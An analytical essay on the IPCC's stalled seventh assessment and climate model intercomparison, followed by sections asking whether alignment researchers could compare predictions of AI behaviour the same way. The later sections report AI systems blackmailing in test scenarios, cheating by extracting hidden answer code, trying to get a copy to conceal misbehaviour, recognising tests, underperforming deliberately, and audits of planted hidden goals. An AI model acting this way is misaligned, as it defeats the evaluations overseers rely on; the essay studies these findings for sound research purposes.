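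This answers much of Oppenheimer's complaint. The designer of a coastal nuclear power station can plan for 2 metres of sea-level rise, while the builder of a car park there can use the likely range. But an engineer can't work out how much extra money to spend on a higher wall from a storyline without a probability, and officials can easily ignore a possibility labelled low confidence.

Consensus also has a political value that a collection of individual expert opinions would lack, because a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute it at the next climate negotiation. The drawback is that every government has to agree, and they haven't been able to agree even on when the seventh assessment should appear.

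### The seventh assessment in December 2026

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement held every five years. The next one ends at a UN summit in November 2028. European countries, small island states, most of the least developed countries and many in Latin America want all three working group reports before then. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* names India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China among those pressing for more time.

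In October governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree for the sixth time running, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They had four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
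| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report, which will use the CMIP7 simulations, appears in spring 2028 in all four timelines, so the argument is about the other two reports. If the gap between the deadline for accepted papers and the report's publication is the same as last time, modellers will need their papers accepted by about the end of 2027.

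Countries that want a later date say that a rushed report would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who have less time for unpaid work and whose research takes longer to reach journals. The concern is reasonable, and Bomzan notes that the authors would have less than three years. The other side suspects that some oil and gas producers want the report on cutting emissions to miss the summit. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter in which ministers from 35 countries came close to saying so. Both motives may be present, since the group asking for delay includes Kenya as well as Saudi Arabia. Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist who helps lead the impacts group, told the Hindustan Times that developing countries would benefit from having the adaptation report before the summit.

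Governments met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, which will let work on the planned reports continue, according to *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). They again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 (Øvrebø, *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The scientists leading the work still recommend 2028, and governments routinely took such advice in previous cycles.

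Drafting has continued regardless. After the October meeting, nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter saying they would keep working, UA.News reports. At the time, the physical science and adaptation groups were preparing their first drafts for review.

The United States has largely left the process. In February 2025, Business Standard reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn American officials and federal scientists from the talks, and in January 2026 the president ordered the country to leave the IPCC. The United States had been the panel's largest funder, contributing an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden. All contributions now total about 3.5 million Swiss francs a year, and Skea has warned that the IPCC may not be able to finish the seventh assessment on that amount. He wants annual contributions of more than 5.8 million francs, deep spending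 cuts, or some of each. American scientists outside the federal government can still serve as authors, and a group of American universities has nominated candidates. But unless the country returns, it will have no delegate when governments go through the summaries line by line.

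## Whether to keep many models of one kind or many kinds of model

Nearly all of the dozens of models in CMIP are comprehensive models, three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere and ocean that include as many processes as the computer can handle. Climate scientists also have other tools, such as models of a single column of air, models that simplify the weather to leave computing time for ice sheets and forests, and more recently neural networks that learn from past weather. A field could have eighty comprehensive models and still neglect these other tools, and critics of CMIP think something like this has happened. As a remedy, some want a few far more detailed models, and others want a wider range of methods.

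### How CMIP has shaped climate research

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that CMIP has drawn effort away from simpler models and towards comprehensive ones. Each phase is an international event, and a centre that wants to influence it needs its newest model ready in time. In 1990 the IPCC's first report still used very simple models for its scenarios, because nobody had the computing power to run the scenarios on comprehensive ones. By 2007, four of the seven figures in the IPCC's summary were based on CMIP results. Ecologists and economists, by comparison, use models of many sizes.

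CMIP may have strengthened this preference but didn't create it. In 1998, only two years after CMIP began, Simon Shackley and colleagues observed that researchers commonly regarded comprehensive models as the best.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also blame CMIP for separating the people who analyse models from the people who build them. Before AMIP, the few people who analysed a simulation had usually helped to write the model and knew its weaknesses. Now anyone can download the output. In their survey, none of the 98 CMIP5 papers that tried to explain the models' results looked closely at the parameterisations. But the survey left out papers that analysed only one or two models, which are the most likely to examine parameterisations closely, so the count is good evidence about researchers who compare many models but much weaker evidence about climate science as a whole. AMIP's founders had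 hoped that developers would learn from comparisons what to fix, but according to Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, developers almost never learn this from CMIP results.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also credit CMIP with saving a great deal of work. It designs the experiments, prepares the input data and defines an output format once for everybody, so that each laboratory doesn't have to. It also connected isolated laboratories and gave them standard experiments, such as the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They conclude that CMIP has made climate research more efficient, but leave open whether it has made it more effective, since a field can work efficiently on the wrong things.

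### The case for a few very detailed models

In *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change*, Palmer and Stevens (2019) argue that today's comprehensive models are the wrong tool for what governments now want from them. They don't doubt that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but they say confidence in this comes mainly from physical reasoning and much simpler models. Comprehensive models could have revealed an important gap in that reasoning but didn't. Regional forecasts are much harder, and Palmer and Stevens think the models do badly at them.

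Charts of global warming hide some of the differences between models because they usually show how far each model departs from its own average for a reference period. If one simulated world averages 13°C in that period and another 15°C, the chart doesn't show the difference. Palmer and Stevens point out that the average temperatures of the CMIP5 models differ by two to three times the warming observed so far. They also compared June-to-August rainfall in three leading models with observations. In many regions the model's error was larger than the change it projected, and in some places it was more than 20 times as large.

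An error in a model's average temperature doesn't necessarily make its projection of warming wrong. In CMIP3, the error was almost unrelated to the projected warming. But the error matters wherever there is a threshold. Ice melts at 0°C, so a model that is 3°C too cold over a mountain range will keep snow that should have melted. Users often correct the output by adding the missing 3°C. Palmer and Stevens object that such corrections work only for linear systems. Adding 3°C to the output doesn't melt the simulated snow, which keeps reflecting sunlight.

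They see little hope in gradual improvement either, since six generations of models over about thirty years have not removed these errors. They want models with a grid of about 1 km, which can calculate thunderstorms and ocean eddies from the equations of motion. Modellers could then drop some of their most troublesome parameterisations.

Such models need enormous computing power. Refining the grid from 100 km to 1 km gives 10,000 times as many columns of air and, if the time step shrinks in proportion, 100 times as many steps. One simulated century would then take roughly as much computing as a million centuries on the coarse grid. Palmer and Stevens therefore call for a coordinated multinational programme. Palmer put the cost at around $100 million a year, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A CERN for Climate Change*. Later proposals were larger. *For a Pluralism of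 Climate Modelling Strategies* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson, 2024) mentions lobbying for $250 million a year and a 2023 summit in Berlin that asked for three to five centres, each with €300 million a year.

Climate research on shared errors gives these proposals some support. Averaging infinitely many CMIP3 models would still have left about half of a typical model's error. If the models' coarse grids cause the remaining error, adding more coarse models can't remove it. A single detailed model with half the typical model's error would do as well as the infinite ensemble.

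Nobody knows whether a finer grid would halve the errors. Palmer and Stevens admit that no theory can predict the improvement and that the only way to find out is to build the models. *The futures of climate modeling* (Bordoni, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some long-standing large-scale errors persist at kilometre scale. Cloud droplets and ice crystals are still far too small for the grid to resolve, so modellers would have to keep tuning their formulas, and each trial run would take far more computation.

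The cost also limits the number of runs, which is a problem because regional forecasts are the main reason for building these models. Near Seattle, internal variability accounts for most of the uncertainty in winter rain and snow even in the 2090s. One kilometre-scale simulation would show a single possible sequence of wet and dry winters in great detail. A planner would need many more simulations to tell which part of that sequence was due to greenhouse gases.

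### The case for several methods

Palmer and Stevens think climate science is short of computing power and an organisation large enough to use it, while Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues think it is short of information that suits particular decisions. They expect different methods to supply different kinds of information, and they want funders to support several at once.

Storylines, which the IPCC has used for extreme sea-level rise, are one of these methods. A researcher can take a past flood, keep that week's winds, and estimate how much rain would have fallen in a warmer atmosphere. This gives no probability, but it shows people in a city what a familiar disaster could look like in future, and it takes far less computing than simulating a century.

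Models of intermediate complexity simplify the atmosphere and ocean. Researchers use the computing time this frees to add vegetation, the carbon cycle or human activity, or to simulate much longer periods. This approach works well if leaving out forests would cause a larger error than representing storms in less detail, but it is poorly suited to studying rainfall in a single valley.

In *The need for pluralism in climate modelling* (2024), the same three researchers add that they do not want to stop the development of comprehensive models or fund every method equally. They also note that users already have an overwhelming amount of climate data, and that somebody needs to assess its quality. They argue that comprehensive models are so expensive that diverting a little of their funding would pay for much more variety. This is a good argument for funding the alternatives, but it weakens the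 argument against a kilometre-scale centre, because funders could pay for both if the alternatives cost so little.

Bordoni and four other climate scientists, including Sarah Kang, recommend combining the methods. They also worry that a massive investment in one would leave too little for the others, and they put more weight on understanding why a model gives the result it does. They point out that the methods depend on one another. Kilometre-scale models need too much computing power to run in large ensembles. Neural networks could produce the ensembles with less, but they need detailed simulations to learn from. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Embracing Diversity for the Future of Climate Modeling*, Kang is a director of the institute, where Stevens also works, so the disagreement is not between rival centres.

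Combining methods is the most convincing of these positions, and it supports building at least one or two kilometre-scale models. Their much finer grids can directly test whether the errors that today's models share come from coarse grids. Funding three to five centres, at a total cost of up to €1.5 billion a year, is harder to justify before the result of that test is known.

### What simpler models contribute

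Some of the most successful climate predictions came from models much simpler than those in CMIP. Bordoni and colleagues describe how Syukuro Manabe and his co-workers began in the 1960s with a model of little more than radiation and convection in a column of air. That model predicted that carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. They then added winds and melting ice, and found that the Arctic would warm more than the tropics. With land and a moving ocean, the model also predicted that land would warm more than the sea and that the Southern Ocean could cool for a while. Observations have since confirmed all of these predictions. Manabe's group knew which process caused which effect because they added one thing at a time, whereas someone who runs a modern comprehensive model sees every effect at once.

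Mark Cane and colleagues made the first successful El Niño forecast, for the 1986 event, by joining a simple model of tropical winds to a simple model of the upper ocean. A later version predicted the 1991 El Niño a year ahead. NOAA still includes this model in its El Niño forecasts, alongside far more complex ones.

These successes show that a model can leave out most of the climate and still predict one part of it well. But they were chosen in hindsight, so they don't indicate how often simple models mislead.

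Manabe's sequence is a model hierarchy, a set of models that runs from simple to complex. The climate scientist Isaac Held argued in 2005 that the field needed hierarchies of lasting value that many groups would share. Biologists have learned a great deal from the bacterium *E. coli* because so many laboratories study it. *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies*, a blog post about Held's essay, complains that cheap computing has pushed climate science away from shared models. Researchers can easily set up their own variant of a simple model, and then nobody can compare the results.

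The post supports using varied models for projections, where there are many sources of error to cover. For research, it recommends studying fewer models more closely. Intercomparison projects don't provide this close study, because they look for behaviour that many models share, and understanding one model takes years of work on it.

### Machine-learned models

Developers build a machine-learned climate model by training a neural network on decades of past weather until it can reproduce that weather. Such models need as little as a thousandth of the computing that conventional ones do, according to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announcement *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn 2026). They are also unlike anything else in the CMIP archive, so they might add the variety that an ensemble of related models lacks.

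Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight of them from six groups. They copied the design of AMIP, the 1990 comparison of atmosphere models. Each model received the observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2024 and simulated the atmosphere five times. Developers could train only on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reanalysis from the European weather forecasting centre, so that the last ten years could serve as a test. One model, DLESyM, slightly broke this rule by training on data up to mid-2016.

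The rules also barred developers from giving their models the carbon dioxide concentration. Because it rises steadily, a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when each large El Niño occurred.

Most of the models reproduced the average climate of recent decades better than GFDL CM4, the one conventional model in the comparison. The best had about half CM4's error in surface air temperature. The comparison favors the neural networks, however, because Henn and colleagues scored every model against ERA5, the dataset the networks were trained on, and CM4's developers had not tuned their model to it. The networks also captured the effects of El Niño well, but most underestimated day-to-day variation in the weather, typically by 2 to 10%.

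The models did much worse on warming. Henn and colleagues checked how closely each model followed the observed warming in the ten test years. They also ran an experiment in which they warmed the whole sea surface by 2 or 4°C. Conventional models and basic physics suggest that land should then warm more than the sea.

| Model | How it works | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is made warmer |
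|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions), Google Research | Physical equations for the flow of air, with a neural network for the rest | Closer to observed | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM, University of Washington and NVIDIA | Network predicts the weather six hours ahead, again and again | Closer to observed | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather (two versions), ArchesWeather group | Network predicts the next day's average weather | Closer to observed | Warms, but without the extra warming |
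| ACE2.1-ERA5, Ai2 | Network predicts the weather six hours ahead | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3, NVIDIA | Network generates snapshots of weather to suit the sea temperatures | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5, University of Maryland | Network predicts one month ahead | Too weak | Cools |

The three models that warmed too little in the test years are the same three that cooled the land. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a weak recent trend is a warning sign. ACE2.1 probably warmed too little because of the ban on using carbon dioxide as an input, since a similar version that received the concentrations did capture the trend. But carbon dioxide and temperature rose together throughout the training years, so that version could have captured the trend by learning this correlation, without representing the greenhouse effect.

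There are no observations of a sea surface 4°C warmer to check a model against, but physics rules out some answers. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) list several physical checks in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*. For example, water vapour in the atmosphere should increase by about 7% for each degree of warming, or about 30% for 4°C, while global rainfall should increase by only 1 to 2% per degree. They also recommend testing machine-learning models first on simplified planets, starting with dry air and no mountains, where scientists can work out the right answer.

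Ullrich and colleagues want a trusted independent party to run the comparisons, and AIMIP doesn't have one yet. Brian Henn of Ai2, who carried out the evaluation, also trained Ai2's entry. He doesn't appear to have favoured it, since it is one of the three entries that cooled the land. The data are published, so anyone can check them.

### How independent can they be?

All eight models were trained on ERA5, so they can all learn errors from the weather model used to make it, especially in rainfall. Henn and colleagues note that ERA5's rainfall trends don't fully match those in observational datasets.

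Suppose that in some region ERA5's rainfall has a typical error of 1 mm a day. Every model copies that error and adds an unrelated one of its own, typically 0.5 mm. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the correlation between the errors of any two models is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+0.25} = 0.8$$

By the formula given earlier for the effective number of models, the eight are then equivalent to

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.8} \approx 1.2$$

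independent ones. Someone who scores them against ERA5 won't notice, because subtracting ERA5 removes the error they share. Only the unrelated 0.5 mm is left, and the eight models look completely independent.

Neural networks trained on ERA5 are not fully independent of conventional models either. The weather model used to produce ERA5 belongs to the ECMWF family, one of the largest in CMIP6. If a neural network and a climate model from that family both overestimate rain by the same amount in the same place, the error may come from the same formula for convection.

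The networks' results differ widely outside the training data, because ERA5 includes no climate with a sea surface 4°C warmer and each design extrapolates differently. Their errors there may be close to independent, but that is little use when three of the eight networks simulate cooling over the continents.

Developers could make the models more independent by training some on a different reanalysis, or directly on satellite and rain gauge data. Henn suggests training on the output of conventional climate models, which would give the networks examples of a warmer world and might well stop them from cooling the land. But the networks would also learn any errors that the CMIP models share, such as the cold tongue error in the Pacific, and their agreement with CMIP would then be very weak evidence that either is right.

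NeuralGCM avoids part of this problem by calculating the flow of air from physical equations. Conventional models use the same equations, but NeuralGCM loses no useful independence by sharing them, because nobody disputes the equations. Its neural network replaces the parameterisations, which are the disputed part of conventional models. But DLESyM did about as well in the warming tests without any such equations, so it is too early to say which design is better.

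## Whether alignment researchers could compare predictions in the same way

Alignment researchers have no common experiment like AIMIP, the comparison of machine-learned climate models, and nobody seems to have published a plan for adapting CMIP to their field.

In CMIP, dozens of climate models predict one planet's climate. The equivalent in alignment would be to use many methods to predict one AI system's behaviour. One group might put the system through thousands of staged situations, another might examine its internal activity, and a third might reason from how its developer trained it. Developers often run one test on many AI systems, which is more like using one climate model to study many planets.

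### Predictions, forecasts and agendas

Researchers could try to compare predictions of how a given system will behave, forecasts of what future systems will be able to do, or whole alignment agendas. A prediction might be that one version of a coding assistant will tamper with its own tests in 5% of attempts at a certain task. A forecast might be that by the end of 2027 some system will complete half of the jobs that take a programmer a week. It makes sense to average either kind. Like climate projections, both depend on stated conditions, such as the tools the system has or the money developers spend on computing, and events can prove them wrong.

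A research agenda is a plan of action, so an average of agendas has no meaning. A town threatened by the sea can build a wall, move inland or spend some money on each, but it can't average the two plans. Similarly, no one averages CMIP's scenarios to find the best climate policy.

Alignment agendas imply predictions that researchers can compare. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant using scalable oversight. Researchers in scalable oversight and in AI control could each predict how often the assistant will insert flaws into its code when nobody is checking, and what share of those flaws a weaker monitor will catch. If their predictions differ, testing the assistant would help settle the disagreement. Researchers who make the same predictions may still disagree about later systems or about priorities, but testing this assistant won't settle that.

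The case for borrowing from climate science then needs four premises:

1. The groups predict the same quantity.
2. Their errors are at least partly independent.
3. Outcomes arrive in time to score the predictions.
4. The system does not change because someone measures it.

Climate science meets the first and last of these conditions with little effort. Everyone means the same thing by the July temperature in Madrid, and the atmosphere does not behave differently when a satellite passes over. Climate science has much more trouble with independent errors and with waiting for outcomes, and all four conditions are in doubt for alignment research.

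### Whether two groups measure the same thing

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public systems. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI (2025) published its tests of Anthropic's Claude models on the same day.

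Anthropic tested four OpenAI systems and two of its own. It accessed OpenAI's systems through the public developer interface, with some of the external safety filters relaxed. In the largest part of the work, an AI agent based on Claude invented situations and played the user in long conversations. Claude then scored the transcripts for behaviour such as flattering users or helping with crimes, in most cases without being told which system it was scoring.

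These common conditions did not suit all the systems equally. Anthropic had built its text-only set-up for Claude, and the OpenAI systems often got the format for using tools wrong. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors of this kind in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate scenario where a system could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for the other four. Claude also did much better at completing a harmful side task unnoticed. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to a set-up that discarded the systems' hidden reasoning between turns.

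The ranking also depended on the test. The first agent, which worked from 250 prepared prompts, found o3 comparable to or better than the Claude systems on most measures. A second agent, which chose its own scenarios and held many short conversations, found o3 no better than the Claude systems. The second agent mostly found ways to misuse the systems, which explains part of the difference. But both agents came from the same company and examined the same version of o3, so a claim that o3 is "better aligned" than Claude depends on which agent tested them. Bowman and colleagues call their prompts fairly arbitrary and say the absolute scores have no meaning.

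The exercise was limited as a comparison of methods because each company used its own tests. Differences between their reports could come from the tests or from the systems. In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes came a little closer to a common experiment by jointly testing a single system, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

A common target and a common set of tasks still aren't enough, because the analyst has to decide what counts as success. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, summarises each system by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the results of about 230 tasks:

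$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system should complete 80% of three-hour tasks.

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. The standard curve can also give odd results. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for failures on easy tasks. Using only the private tasks lowered the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this excluded a handful of public tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well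 on. Even so, the estimates from reasonable modelling choices generally stayed within the published margins of error, and METR identifies the selection of tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, is a different matter. It cheated more often than any public system METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

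| How METR counts an attempt that involves cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the standard interval is 8 times the lower end. In this case, the analyst's decision affects the estimate more than sampling error does. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

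The correct rule for scoring stolen answers depends on the question being asked, so more data would not reveal it. An employer who wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure, while someone worried about what Sol could do to a badly protected computer might count it as a success. Two groups' predictions of "Sol's time horizon" could therefore differ by a factor of 20 and both be right.

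Shared inputs also cause problems, as CMIP's ozone file did. When METR (2026) introduced the current task set, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. According to METR's later analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Anyone who predicts results on these tasks inherits the same errors. One of the main contributors to the time-horizon research, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate its precision and that some mistake a time horizon for how long an AI can work on its own.

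A deeper difficulty is that a prediction about "intelligence" or "alignment" could mean different things to different researchers. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views. Some researchers treat intelligence as one general capacity that every system has to some degree, while others treat it as a collection of separate abilities that depend on context. When a larger system improves on many tests, the first group sees progress towards general intelligence and the second sees better performance on those tests. The first group also looks for one solution to alignment, and the second for many local ones.

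Researchers can avoid this problem by predicting events instead of traits. Two people who disagree about what intelligence is can still predict how often Sol will open the hidden answer file in 500 attempts at a certain task. They will argue afterwards about what the result means, as climate scientists do. But such events are narrow, and even a long list of them might not settle whether anyone should trust the system with a power station.

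### Whether their mistakes are independent

Nobody seems to have measured how much the errors of different alignment research groups overlap. But there is plenty of evidence that language models share errors, which matters because researchers increasingly use them to run tests and judge the answers. If ten groups all use Claude as the judge, their results can all be wrong for the same reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the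 same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has described a direct connection between the models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If $c_{\text{exp}}$ is this expected share and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the observed one, their similarity is

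$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A pair that matches on 91% of questions would score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take into account the models' stated probabilities. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

They also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. A large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family 67% of the time. On a version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A group that used only this judge would have wrongly ranked the small Qwen model above the Llama model.

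Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine such judges from seven model families. Each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier for the effective number of climate models, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, compared with about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent judges.

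Kohli's results may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because people disagree on many of the items and Kohli counts any departure from the human majority as an error. If nine models all read an ambiguous sentence in the same defensible way, but most people read it differently, the models would be counted as sharing an error. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found substantial correlation among ten judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, an analyst who ignored this correlation would have declared one system significantly better than another without enough evidence.

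Numerical predictions are closer to what a common experiment would collect, and their correlations are higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 small models' rough estimates of quantities. If the models' errors were independent, averaging the estimates would have reduced the typical error almost fourfold, but in most of the tests it barely helped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions. The last column of the table uses the formula for the effective number. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues report their own figures, and the other two are calculated from the published correlations.

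| Study | Language models | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 estimators | 0.64 to 0.83 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |

As with climate models, part of the correlation between forecasters may come from outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its correlation of 0.77 between models with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but that range comes from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder to predict. The three models probably share errors, though perhaps not three to five times as much as people do.

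An average correlation can also hide the risk that every method fails at once. Suppose three methods are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they will all be wrong together one time in eight. But if either exactly one method is wrong or all three are, with all four possibilities equally likely, they will all be wrong together one time in four. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports something similar in practice. All 67 models in one test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5%, while the pairwise correlations implied about 2%. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and 17 problems are not many, but the mathematical point doesn't depend on them.

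A comparison could still be useful, because CMIP's models share errors too. Climate scientists can allow for these errors because they can measure them using the archive.

Alignment methods may also differ from one another more than language models do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in AI systems and had an AI agent look for them with various tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent noticed that a system deferred to users who were wrong in 17 of 64 attempts. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program, it noticed this in 41. For a system that withheld information to protect animals, the agent did better with conversation alone, succeeding 60 times compared with 37 when it also had Petri transcripts. The two approaches missed different things even though both used the same language model as the investigator.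 A mixture of behavioural tests, inspection of internals and human judgement might do better, but researchers would have to test this.

### Whether outcomes arrive in time

A climate scientist who projects the temperature of 2060 will probably never learn how accurate the projection was. AI researchers can check some predictions much sooner, because a new system appears every few months. In its report on GPT-5, METR predicted that further small improvements to that system were unlikely to create serious risks through automated AI research, or through AI systems that copy themselves and escape control. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within months. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it a low-risk improvement in line with the trend.

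That prediction could be checked quickly, but METR did the checking itself, and "unlikely" is too vague to score. Quick releases are also much less useful for testing predictions about rare disasters. Suppose one group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per release and another puts it at 5%. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would shift the odds toward the first group by a factor of only 2.3, and waiting for a catastrophe to settle the question would defeat the purpose of the research.

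Climate scientists deal with the long wait partly through perfect-model tests, in which one model stands in for reality. Auditing exercises are a close counterpart in alignment research. One team secretly trains a bad habit or hidden goal into an AI system, and other teams try to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can score everyone at once. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example in 2025. The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the process that rewards the system during training, and three of the four teams discovered it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another exercise that year, teams that could only talk to the systems failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

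Human teams are slow to organise, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent and provides 56 systems for it to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that showed it and by training on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the systems not to confess. The agent investigated each system 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

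The agent's success depended heavily on how the systems had been trained to show the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of systems, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The best tool made the system continue various raw texts outside the usual chat format. It raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, and the rate on the document-trained systems to over 80%. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse.

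Anyone who had tested these tools only on document-trained systems would have been far too confident in them. The analyst in a perfect-model test guards against this by excluding models closely related to the one standing in for reality. The equivalent in auditing would be to score teams on behaviours that outsiders had planted using a method the teams had never seen.

A harder problem is that nobody plants the behaviours that matter most. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, easily readable part of a system, so a planted habit may be easier to find than one that emerged on its own. A method that scores well in an audit could therefore still miss a natural fault. A bad score is more useful, since a method that can't find a simple planted habit is unlikely to find a subtler one. Perfect-model tests are also more informative when a method fails than when it passes.

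AI systems also keep changing. The Earth of 2060 will be warmer but will obey the same physics, whereas the AI systems of 2028 may differ from today's in ways that make a group's past record of predictions worthless. Researchers could test this by scoring the same groups on successive generations of systems and checking whether the good predictors stay good.

### Whether a system behaves differently under test

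CMIP's predictions don't affect how the climate behaves, but an AI system may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It receives both tests and real requests as text, which can contain clues about which it is dealing with. METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the system tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

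METR was mainly testing what Sol could do, and its report doesn't measure how often the system recognised a test or whether it then behaved better. The report is fairly good evidence that systems reason about being tested, but much weaker evidence that tests give the wrong answer. AuditBench shows at least that the two can occur together. In one of its planted behaviours, the system gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through conversation alone. One tool, which got the system to write the user's side of a conversation, revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the system, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

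A clean test result is much less informative if the system can recognise tests. If a system would pass whether it is well behaved or only behaves well when it suspects a test, passing doesn't help researchers tell which is true. Ten groups using ten different tests would have the same problem if the system recognised all ten, even though their agreement would look impressive. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later systems misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

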